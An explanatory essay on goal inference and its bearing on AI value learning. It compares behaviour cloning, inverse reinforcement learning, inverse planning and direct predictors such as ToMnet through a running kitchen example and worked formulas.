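# Goal inference without explicit goal representations, and what it means for value learning

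## The question and the terms it rests on

Goal inference means using someone's actions to work out what they are trying to achieve. People do it constantly, and researchers in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence (AI) have built models that do it. Many of these models contain a part that represents the goal. Others have no such part and predict what a person or robot will do next directly from images or recorded movements. The question is whether a system without a part for the goal can support *value learning*, in which an AI uses a person's behaviour to work out what they want and then acts on it.

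Every morning a woman walks into a kitchen with two open shelves and goes to the left shelf, where the tea is. The coffee is on the right shelf. One day somebody has swapped the tea and coffee, and she can see this from the door. A model of her habit, built from a log of past mornings, predicts that she will go left, while a model of her goal predicts that she will go right, to the tea.

The two models agreed every day until the swap, so a longer log of the same mornings would not have shown which described her better, but a more varied log might have. If her flatmates had moved the jars around every week, a model that only picks up patterns in her movements could have learned that she ends up at the tea jar wherever it stands. It would then correctly predict what she does after the swap, with no part set aside for a goal. Much of the disagreement about direct prediction is about this possibility,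 and about whether predicting the swap correctly is enough.

### Policies, rewards and two ways of learning from behaviour

The *agent* acts, and the *observer* watches and predicts or interprets what the agent does. At each step the agent is in a *situation* $s$ (usually called a state in technical papers) and takes an *action* $a$. In the kitchen, $s$ covers where the woman stands and which jar is on which shelf, and $a$ is a move to the left or the right. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. If she goes left on 97 mornings out of 100, then $\pi(\text{left} \mid s) = 0.97$.

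A policy describes what the agent does, and a *reward function* $r(s,a)$ scores situations and actions by how much the agent wants them. Ending up with tea might score 1 and ending up with coffee 0.2. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that plans perfectly picks the policy with the highest expected total:

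$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To make a prediction from a reward function, an observer also needs to know what each action leads to. Swapping the jars changes what moving left leads to but does not change $r$, so a model that contains $r$ can produce a new prediction on the morning of the swap.

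*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy recorded actions. As Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it, the method takes pairs of situations and actions from a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ and looks for the policy under which those actions are most probable:

$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

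This is ordinary supervised learning and uses no reward. The network learns which action goes with each situation, just as it might learn which label goes with each photograph.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) recovers a reward function from behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains it as the inverse of reinforcement learning, which maps a reward function to behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The assumption that the behaviour is optimal causes problems discussed below. Inverse planning, a close relative from cognitive science, infers what goal would have led a planning agent to act as observed.

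The inversion has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. A more troublesome ambiguity is that "she likes being at the left shelf" and "she likes tea" both fit what she did every morning before the swap.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), compares behaviour cloning and IRL using the example of a robot learning from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. Behaviour cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL might recover a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and the robot can apply that preference to streets outside the demonstrations.

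Value learning is broader than either method. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term for algorithms that learn what goals to pursue by inferring human preferences, and treats IRL as a leading way to do it. But IRL stops once it has a reward function. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes an approach that observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better according to those preferences. Soares's early paper on the problem, *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), stresses the last step. He argues that a system could be intelligent enough to understand what people intended and still not act accordingly, unless its builders construct it to pursue those intentions.

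People can say what they want as well as show it through their behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that asking for coffee at eight every morning is far easier than making it at eight for several days so that a machine can learn the preference. The dispute over goal representations, though, is mostly about what an observer can infer from behaviour.

### Where a model holds the goal, if it holds one

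An *explicit goal representation* is a separate part of a model that stands for the goal and that somebody can read, change and reuse. A system with no symbols for goals may still have explicit goals, and a system with no explicit goals may still have information about goals. Distinguishing these three easily confused properties takes four cases.

| Case | What the kitchen model contains | Can somebody read the goal and change it? |
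| --- | --- | --- |
| A symbolic goal from a list | A probability for each of two labels, "tea" and "coffee" | Yes, by name |
| A learned but separate goal variable | A string of numbers that the rest of the model takes as an input | Yes, by putting in a different string, though the numbers may have no names |
| A goal spread through a network's activity | No part set aside, but a pattern across many units that differs between people after tea and people after coffee | Only after finding the pattern, and perhaps not cleanly even then |
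| No goal information | A tally: left 97, right 3 | There is nothing to read |

A symbolic label and a learned goal variable are both explicit, but only the label is symbolic. Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, conflate explicit with symbolic. They trained a network to take an overhead picture of a small robot and produce a picture of the path it would take. They chose not to ask whether the network could identify the robot's goal, for two reasons. The first, that a goal is a hidden variable which may not exist and is open to interpretation, is fair. The second, that handling an explicit goal "presumes preadapted ability to reason symbolically", is wrong as a general claim.

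Standard textbook material provides a counterexample. Gammelli and colleagues describe policies of the form $\pi(a \mid s, \omega)$, where $\omega$ stands for an outcome, such as the final position of a robot's gripper. Engineers tag each recorded movement with the outcome it reached, then train the policy to reproduce the movement given the tag. A gripper position is a few numbers, and the system doesn't need to reason with symbols, but an engineer can still set $\omega$ to a new position and get actions aimed at it. Gammelli and colleagues expect such a policy to work better on unseen goals than one that only copies the demonstrations, because it separates reaching an outcome from whatever reward the demonstrator had in mind.

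It is harder to tell whether a network has goal information spread through its activity or none at all. Chen and colleagues take their network's success to suggest that it represents the robot's mental state "at least implicitly". They also concede that no experiment of this kind, on humans or machines, can prove whether an observer fully models an actor or merely appears to. Accurate prediction on familiar cases can't prove it, because the tally and a network full of information about tea give the same output as long as the tea stays on the left. Moving the jars is one way to distinguish them, and examining the network's internal activity is another. Even if the information is there, the network may not use it to make its predictions, and an assistant may not be able to extract it and act on it.

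### What value learning needs beyond prediction

An observer can predict behaviour very well and still be unable to do three things that value learning requires: rank outcomes that never occurred in its data, keep that ranking when the surroundings or the agent's abilities change, and separate what a person wants from their mistakes and false beliefs.

Suppose the tea runs out. A predictor has to forecast what the woman will do, but it doesn't have to judge what should happen next. An assistant on its way to the shop has to choose between green tea, cocoa and more coffee, and the log of her mornings contains no green tea or cocoa. Soares gives a more alarming example, in which the training data rate real cases of happy people highly and real cases of pointless suffering poorly. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A powerful system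 following that rule might build animatronic puppets, because the data included no puppets marked as worthless. The danger is greater for an assistant than for a predictor because an assistant searches for outcomes that score highly, and such a search tends to reach outcomes that the data barely cover.

The swap changes the surroundings. Ng and Russell favor rewards over policies because they consider the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Abilities can change too, and Gammelli and colleagues note that the best policy for an expert may be a poor one for a machine with a different body. A robot on wheels cannot copy the woman's steps when it fetches the tea, but it needs to end up with the same jar.

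Economists have argued over the same issue for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, from "structural" ones, which are meant to recover the preferences and beliefs behind it. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so past purchases provide almost no evidence from which a reduced-form model could predict the effects of a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the high tax and computed how the car market would settle under other rates. Rawat and Rust grant that reduced-form models can predict the effects of some changes when history contains enough variation, as it does when flatmates keep moving the jars.

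A reward function does not by itself guarantee a stable ranking. Rawat and Rust show that reward functions which fit observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour when the consequences of actions change. For example, a reward function based on the woman liking to be at the left shelf fails on the morning of the swap, just as the tally does. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) traces part of the problem to means and ends. People value some outcomes only because they lead to others, as the woman values the left shelf only for the tea. The paper argues that IRL as usually set up captures how much people value an outcome but not why.

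If the cupboards have doors and someone swaps the jars overnight, the woman, half asleep, will go left as usual and make coffee from the jar she finds there. A predictor that foresaw all of this would have made no error. But an assistant that concludes she now prefers coffee, and serves it from then on, has treated her mistake as a preference. An explicit model can make this error as easily as a direct one, because IRL that assumes optimal behaviour and full knowledge will also infer that she wanted coffee.

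Economists' principle of revealed preference treats choices as a perfect guide to goals. According to *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, human behaviour often violates this principle, so accurate inference has to allow for typical human irrationality. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still learning how to get what they want, such as a guest on her first morning in the kitchen. They model the person as improving over time, and prove that some preference-learning methods then have guarantees, while in other cases no guarantee is possible. Christiano sees a difficulty in finding a better policy than the one the observer is learning from. An observer that matched the woman's behaviour exactly would make the coffee too.

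### Scale and the designer's list

The weakness of direct predictors on these points matters because such predictors are easy to scale. Behaviour cloning needs only pairs of situations and actions, which are available in enormous quantities. Sun and van der Schaar describe the first stage of training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as behaviour cloning in which the text so far is the situation and the next word or word fragment is the action. With more data, computing power and parameters, such models became able to understand complex tasks that they had not been specifically trained on, without anyone having to list the goals that people pursue when they write.

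An explicit model usually needs someone to supply the possible goals. If the list contains only tea and coffee and the woman has come in for the sugar, the model will divide its probability between tea and coffee, and more data will not add sugar to the list. Classical IRL has the same dependence in a milder form. In the version that Gammelli and colleagues teach, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$. The designer chooses the features $\phi$ and the algorithm learns only the weights $w$, so the weights can reflect a driver's dislike of stop signs only if some feature registers stop signs.

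This is a tendency, though, with at least one large exception. Rawat and Rust report that researchers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips and fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They believe this is the largest published real-world use of IRL. So learning a reward at scale is possible, but it probably helped that everyone in the data was choosing a route, so the designers knew in advance what kind of preference to look for.

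## Inferring goals by inverting a model of planning

Inverse planning represents the agent's goal explicitly in the model. The observer lists the agent's possible goals, works out what a planning agent would do to achieve each one, and picks the goal that makes the observed actions least surprising. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare this to vision, which recovers a scene from an image and so reverses computer graphics, just as the observer reverses planning by recovering a goal from actions. Neither problem has a unique answer without prior assumptions.

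### The calculation

The observer starts with a list of goals and a prior probability for each, meaning how likely the goal seemed before the agent moved. A planner then takes each goal, together with a map of the surroundings, and returns the probability of every action. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the two:

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid g)\, P(g)$$

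Here $g$ is a goal, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every goal on the list and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

If the planner always took the best route, a single stray step would rule a goal out for good. Most models therefore use a Boltzmann-rational planner, which usually takes the better action but sometimes doesn't:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

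Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ to an agent with goal $g$. For an agent that only wants to reach a place at the lowest cost, this value is minus the total cost of the trip that begins with $a$. At $\beta = 0$ the agent moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it takes the best action more reliably.

Return to the kitchen on the morning of the swap, with the tea now on the right. The woman stands midway between the shelves, three steps from each. Every step costs 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the observer gives tea and coffee equal priors. If she wants tea, a step to the right begins a trip that costs 3 in all, while a step to the left begins one that costs 5, because she has to come back. The probability that she steps right is then

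$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-5}} \approx 0.88$$

If she wants coffee, the costs are swapped, and the probability that she steps right is 0.12. She steps right, so with equal priors the probability that she wants tea is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. The costs of the two directions differ by 2 again at the next step, so if she steps right again, the probability rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 0.98.

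Both assumptions strongly affect the inference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first step to the right would raise the probability of tea only to 0.55, because an agent that erratic might step anywhere. The prior can also outweigh the evidence. An observer who has seen her choose tea on 97 mornings out of 100 might start at 0.97, and one step to the *left* would then lower the probability of tea only to 0.81. A second step to the left would lower it to 0.37, making coffee more likely than tea.

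The same machinery predicts actions. The observer works out what the agent would do next under each goal and averages, weighting each goal by its current probability:

$$P(\text{next action} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{g} P(\text{next action} \mid g)\, P(g \mid \text{actions})$$

After two steps to the right, this gives a probability of 0.87 that the third step will also be to the right. If someone moves the jars, the observer updates the map, keeps the same goal probabilities and reruns the planner.

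### Testing the scheme against people

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move across a 17-by-9 grid, past a wall, towards one of three places marked A, B and C. The experimenters described the dot as an alien with a goal. Each clip paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

In some clips, the wall had a gap that led straight to B. A dot that goes around a solid wall may well be heading for B on the other side, but going around a wall with such a gap is evidence against B, since an agent that wanted B would have gone through. The viewers' ratings changed accordingly, which is hard to explain unless people consider the routes that an agent could have taken but didn't.

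The study compared people's judgements with those of three versions of inverse planning, which differ in what counts as a goal, and with a rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the agent last moved towards. In a second experiment, also with 16 people, viewers saw a complete path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on it. In a third, 23 people saw complete routes and predicted the route from a new starting place. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

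| Model | Goal partway along a path | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb: the last step | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the rule of thumb comes within 0.01 of the best planning model. On most paths the latest step points toward the goal, so a model that uses only that step does nearly as well, and a high overall correlation is poor evidence that people are inverting a planner. The useful trials are those where the last few steps fit goals A and B equally well and only the earlier detour distinguishes them. On these trials, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The planning models also gave A a higher probability, while the rule of thumb gave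 the two goals about equal probability.

The third experiment distinguishes the accounts more clearly. After viewers saw an alien pass through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points, they expected it to visit that square again from a new one. The model with a stop on the way matched how quickly this expectation grew. The rule of thumb had no natural way to make such a prediction, and Baker and colleagues had to extend it before they could score it. But the rule is crude, and a cue-based model that used more than the last step might do much better, so the experiment counts against this rule more than against movement cues in general.

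No single kind of goal best matched people's judgments in every experiment. People seemed to think in terms of changing goals in the first two experiments and stops along the way in the third, and the researchers had written both options in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers also infer which kind of goal to consider. In each experiment, the kind that best explained the clips as a whole also best matched the viewers' judgments. But an observer who infers the kind of goal still needs a list of kinds to choose from.

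### From a list of goals to a reward function

A goal such as "reach the tea" can be written as a reward function that pays 1 for reaching the tea and 0 for everything else. Once goals are rewards, nothing restricts the observer to rewards of that simple form. Bayesian IRL applies the same rule to reward functions in general:

$$P(r \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid r)\, P(r)$$

The observer can now represent somebody who likes tea a lot, likes coffee a little and hates walking past the bin. But there are infinitely many reward functions, so the observer can no longer run the planner once for each. The usual remedy is the weighted sum of features described earlier.

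Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a form that many later methods build on. Suppose the data are drivers' routes, and the features are miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would match the drivers' average mileage and average number of turns. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits itself to the least beyond those averages. Where actions have certain outcomes, it takes the form

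$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)}$$

where $\tau$ is a whole route, $\phi(\tau)$ adds up its features, $w$ holds the weights and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Learning is a matter of correcting the weights. If routes drawn from the model contain more motorway than the real drivers' routes do, the algorithm lowers the weight on motorway, and it stops when the averages agree.

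This resembles the earlier Boltzmann formula, but it scores whole routes instead of single steps. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street. A step-by-step planner that values each street by the best route onward splits its probability evenly at the first junction, giving the routes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The maximum-entropy model gives each route 1/3, because its probabilities depend on how good the routes are, not on where they fork.

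Learned rewards can also be combined with lists of goals. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. They used the trained model to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from the first part of a trip. Predicting the destination is inverse planning, with destinations as the goals. The planner's costs were learned from the driving data, whereas Baker and colleagues set the cost of a step in their maze models by its length.

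Psychologists have since brought the method back to their own field. Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, reviews the proposal that people's ability to reason about mental states can be formalised as IRL. On this view, a person predicts what somebody will do by running a reinforcement-learning model with that person's supposed beliefs and desires, and infers those beliefs and desires by inverting the model. Adding beliefs gives an observer more ways to explain the same action. When the woman goes left to a closed cupboard that now holds coffee, she may want coffee, or she may want tea and think it is still there. The maze models could not have distinguished these explanations, because they assumed that the agent could see everything.

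### Plans that fail or double back

Boltzmann noise is an odd model of human error because it assumes that people know the value of every action and occasionally choose a worse one by chance. People more often make mistakes because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds this kind of mistake into the planner.

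The test world is a maze with locked doors, keys that each work once, and three coloured gems. In one case the agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind two doors. It picks up a key and uses it on the nearer door without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer get the gem. Some older methods for recognising plans assume that every goal stays achievable, so they can't make a sensible inference in this case. A person watching would still say that the agent wanted the blue gem.

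In this model, the agent draws a random search budget, usually a moderate one, and looks ahead until the budget runs out. It then walks towards the most promising place it has found. When that partial plan ends, or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again. Because its search is limited, the agent can walk into a dead end even while trying its best to reach its goal.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) inverts this model. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. With every new observation, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that match what the agent did, and can drop those that have become implausible. It plans only about as far as the agent has got, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal.

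In a pilot study, eight people judged ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. SIPS correlated with their average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann planner. One path shows why they differ. The agent picks up a key useful for reaching the yellow gem, then turns back for another key that it would need only for the blue one. People and SIPS switched to blue as the agent turned back. Bayesian IRL kept giving yellow a high probability, because Boltzmann noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo a step it has just taken.

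Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. The table gives the results three-quarters of the way through the agent's actions, with the average computing time per step. The last column gives results for a version of Bayesian IRL that received the observed paths in advance. This version couldn't be used live, but it shows how well the Boltzmann model performs when computation isn't a constraint.

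| Task and number of goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL does no better than guessing on the gem and server tasks, because its calculation had not converged after 250,000 iterations. The version that was given the paths names the right goal more often than SIPS on all four tasks at this point. SIPS also had an advantage, since its own model of the agent had generated the inefficient paths. The results are therefore strong evidence that SIPS needs less computation and is closer to human judgement, but weaker evidence that it is better at finding the goal.

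### What the observer has to supply

All of these methods need somebody to provide the goals and the rules of the world. SIPS chose among at most 20 goals. Baker and colleagues gave their models the cost of each step and the effect of each movement, which they had not told the human viewers. They argue that people plausibly bring such knowledge with them, but agree that this needs testing. Somebody also has to build a new model for each setting. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) observe that every probabilistic model of this kind so far describes one particular agent at one particular task, such as a student choosing among food trucks. They offer a small programming language called memo, with built-in terms such as "knows" and "wants", that makes it quicker to model a new situation, though a researcher still has to write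 the model.

Inverse planning also takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for each goal and the number of possible situations grows rapidly as the world gets richer. The server task above has about $10^{30}$ of them. An observer who sees only a snapshot, such as someone standing next to a key, also has to consider every path that might have led there. An earlier method needed over 300,000 simulated paths per goal in a 7-by-7 grid. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, reached comparable quality with 10 by tracing paths backwards from where the agent was seen. They borrowed this technique from computer graphics, where software traces light backwards from the camera to avoid computing rays that never reach it. Much of the computation is therefore due to naive algorithms rather than to inverse planning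 itself.

Better algorithms don't help if the planner describes the agent poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on agents that didn't match its planning model. On the block-spelling task, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent when the agents judged their progress by a much cruder measure than the one in the model, though part of that drop was probably because those agents were so erratic. SIPS did reasonably well on paths made by five real people, with 79 percent accuracy on the gems and 73 percent on the blocks. Its accuracy could go up when the agents planned better than the planner in the model.

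Inverse planning may also misdescribe how observers infer goals. In Nakahashi and Yamada's *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), 47 people watched an agent gather parts and guessed which product it was making, when several different sets of parts could make the same product. Full inverse planning, which weighs every possible plan, correlated with their judgements at 0.765, compared with 0.916 for a variant biased towards plans that are easy to predict. The full model did worse the more parts the agent still had to collect. Nakahashi and Yamada had chosen tasks on which the two models disagree, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in everyday cases. A model that fits human guesses less well may still infer the agent's goal more accurately, which matters for value learning because the aim there is to get the person's goal right, not to reproduce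 an onlooker's opinion of it.

### Letting language models do the modelling

Large language models encode a lot of everyday knowledge, such as what people do in kitchens and what keys are for, so they are obvious candidates for the set-up work that researchers used to do by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a model that handles both text and images to do all of this work. From a description of the situation, it writes a program that defines the objects, the possible actions and their effects. It also writes down what the agent might want and believe, and converts the pictures into a form that the program can use. A descendant of SIPS then does the inference with a Boltzmann-rational planner and Bayes' rule, without further use of the language model.

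The system, called LIRAS, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fairly cheap model. Ying and colleagues compared its judgements with people's on nine measures, including what a student believes about food trucks, how much an astronaut dislikes certain terrain, and which gem a player wants. The correlation averaged about 0.77, compared with 0.63 for OpenAI's o3, a much stronger reasoning model that answered the questions directly. When they removed only the planner, so that Gemini wrote the same programs but had to answer from them by itself, the average fell to about 0.24. Evidently, a correct description of the situation was not enough for Gemini to arrive at a sensible probability.

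One pair of mazes shows what the planner contributes. The pictures are identical, but in one version a key opens a single door and in the other it opens every door of its colour. When keys were reusable, people saw that the agent's path fit gem A as well as gem B. LIRAS made the same adjustment because the new rule changes the program its planner uses. The language models answering alone still chose B.

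However, o3 matched people slightly better than LIRAS did on three of the nine measures. Newer models have since overtaken o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so we can't tell from these figures whether a current model needs a separate planner. LIRAS has also worked only in grid worlds, with descriptions that spelled out the possible actions and the rules.

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) keeps much less of the original scheme. It uses ordinary video of people. One video-language model proposes up to five goals in plain words, such as "make coffee", and a second picks the goal that best fits the video. On multiple-choice questions about people's intentions, the second model got 79.9 percent right on the validation set and 85.2 percent on the test set, where humans got 78.5 percent.

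In those trials, though, the test supplied five possible answers, so someone had again listed the candidate goals in advance. When the system had to propose its own goals, its answers shared about a fifth of their words with the reference answers. An untrained model half the size of the one proposing goals, answering directly, did about as well on word overlap and came closer to the reference answers in meaning. Proposing the right goal is still hard for such systems, while choosing among sensible goals now looks like the easier part of the task.

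The two designs also differ in what they make explicit. LIRAS has an explicit goal, a model of how the world works and a planner that connects them, although a language model wrote the first two. IntentVLM states the goal in a sentence that anyone can read or replace, but it has no planner. Its second model judges how well the sentence fits the video without computing what a person with that goal would do. Shown the woman on the morning of the swap, it might well answer "make tea", but getting from that answer to the right-hand shelf would take another system.

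## Predicting behaviour straight from what is seen

A direct predictor leaves out the planner and the goal, so its designers don't have to decide in advance what the agent might want. Chen and colleagues built the clearest small example, a network that outputs only a picture.

### A picture in, a picture out

A robot drove around a pen that held green circles, which stood for food, and sometimes a red obstacle. An overhead camera took a 64 × 64 pixel image. From this, a network with about 570,000 parameters predicted another image of the same size, which showed the robot's whole path as a dark smear and left out any food the robot had reached. The network received no labels, coordinates or motor commands. Training reduced the squared error between its image and the real outcome, pixel by pixel.

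The robot ran one of four programs. It drove straight to the food, took a bend on the way, zigzagged, or drove straight to the food unless an obstacle stood in between, in which case it stayed put. For the first three programs, the input image showed the first half of the path. The network succeeded on 98.5 percent of test scenes without being told which program was running.

The scoring was lenient, though. An automatic check passed a prediction if the drawn path came within one robot-diameter of the food. Three of the programs always took the robot to the food, so a path with its bends in the wrong places could still pass. Chen and colleagues also left out the 6.65 percent of cases in which their software couldn't locate the path or the food.

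Chen and colleagues asked whether an observer could picture goal-directed behaviour with no notion of goals. They suggest this ability may have been an evolutionary precursor of reasoning about minds. Because they worked in pixels, they also didn't have to choose which objects and actions to build in, so the designer no longer supplies a list of goals.

Pixel error has a side effect when the future is uncertain. Suppose the robot will cross a certain pixel with probability $p$, and the network draws that pixel with darkness $d$ between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is

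$$p\,(1-d)^2 + (1-p)\,d^2$$

which is smallest at $d = p$. The best image is therefore a grey average of the possible futures. When Chen and colleagues showed the network only the starting position for all four programs, it often did draw a blur, though it sometimes drew one of the possible paths. The blur carries real information about where the robot may go, but two grey paths on one image don't show that the robot will take one or the other and never half of each.

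### The false-belief test

The robot always drove to the nearest food it could "see". Each scene had two pieces of food and an obstacle, which sometimes hid the nearer piece from the robot but not from the overhead camera. Chen and colleagues first trained an observer only on scenes where the robot could see the nearer piece, then trained another on an even mix of scenes where that piece was visible to the robot and scenes where it was hidden.

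| Training scenes | Success where the nearest food was visible | Success where it was hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible only | 97.3% | 56.8% |
| Half visible, half hidden | 98.2% | 100% |

In the visible-only scenes, "go to the nearest food" and "go to the nearest food you can see" predict exactly the same paths, so the network had no way to learn which rule the robot followed. In the same way, the log of mornings before the swap fitted both a habit of going left and a taste for tea. The second row shows that the network could learn the right rule, so the missing scenes explain the failure. The network hadn't cleanly learned the wrong rule either, because an observer that always predicted the nearest food would have failed nearly every hidden scene. The 56.8 percent result looks more like an unstable guess between the two pieces of food.

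After the balanced training, Chen and colleagues moved the obstacle so that it hid the farther food instead of the nearer one, and the predicted path changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the network used the obstacle's position. Changing the objects' sizes did little harm to the predictions. Shifting the colours of the food and the obstacle towards each other by 40 percent made the predictions worse, and at 60 percent they failed. If 60 percent means 60 percent of the way, the food by then looked more like an obstacle than like food, so the failure is unsurprising. It does show that the network's predictions depended on particular colours rather than on anything more general.

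I would not call this a false-belief test. In the classic version, the Sally-Anne test, someone sees an object in one place, the object moves while they aren't looking, and the observer has to predict that they will search the old place. Chen's robot never believed anything that later became false. It had no memory or camera. Its program checked whether a straight line from the robot to the food crossed the obstacle. Only the observer trained on too narrow a set of scenes was mistaken.

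The test resembles level-1 perspective-taking, which *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines as judging what another person can see, as opposed to how it looks to them. Even this comparison may overstate the network's ability, because the rule depends only on geometry in the image, and a network can learn it without separating the robot's view from its own.

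### Compressing an agent into a vector

Chen's network learned about one robot and had nowhere to store what made that robot different from another. ToMnet, short for Theory of Mind network, has a place for this. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained it on many artificial agents in small grid worlds, so that it could watch an agent it had never met and quickly adapt its predictions. It has three parts:

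$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{char}}), \qquad \hat{\pi}(a \mid s, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$$

The network $f$ turns each past episode $\tau_j$ into a vector, and the sum of these vectors, $e_{\text{char}}$, describes the agent's character. The network $g$ combines $e_{\text{char}}$ with what the agent has done so far in the current episode to describe the agent's present state of mind. A prediction network uses both descriptions and the current situation to assign probabilities to the agent's next action. It also predicts which object the agent will eventually take and how often the agent will visit each square, with later visits counting for less.

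The simplest experiment shows what the character vector can do. Each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. In one population, most agents strongly favoured a single move, and in another, most mixed their moves. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with a parameter $\alpha$ of 0.01 for the first population and 3 for the second. After an observer has seen an agent make $n$ moves, $n_a$ of them of type $a$, the ideal prediction is

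$$P(\text{next move is } a) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{n + 5\alpha}$$

If an agent goes left once, the probability that it goes left again is 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. ToMnet's predictions closely matched the ideal ones, although nobody had given it the formula.

Other agents had preferences. Each got a reward for reaching one of four objects and a small penalty for every step, and planned its route perfectly. When the character vector had only two numbers, agents that preferred the same object had similar vectors, so a researcher could read off the preferred object. This was true even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the agent's next action. Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the agents a very high penalty for moving. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again. If the agent had taken the nearest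 object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since the agent might have liked that object or just disliked walking. Inverse planning reaches the same conclusion by explicitly comparing rewards and penalties.

ToMnet was trained to predict agents' behaviour, not to output a reward function. The agents' preferences appeared in the vector because they improved the predictions. The behaviour revealed little beyond each agent's favourite object, because the experimenters drew the rewards so that one object usually got nearly all of the total. An assistant choosing a substitute when the tea runs out needs the rest of the ranking.

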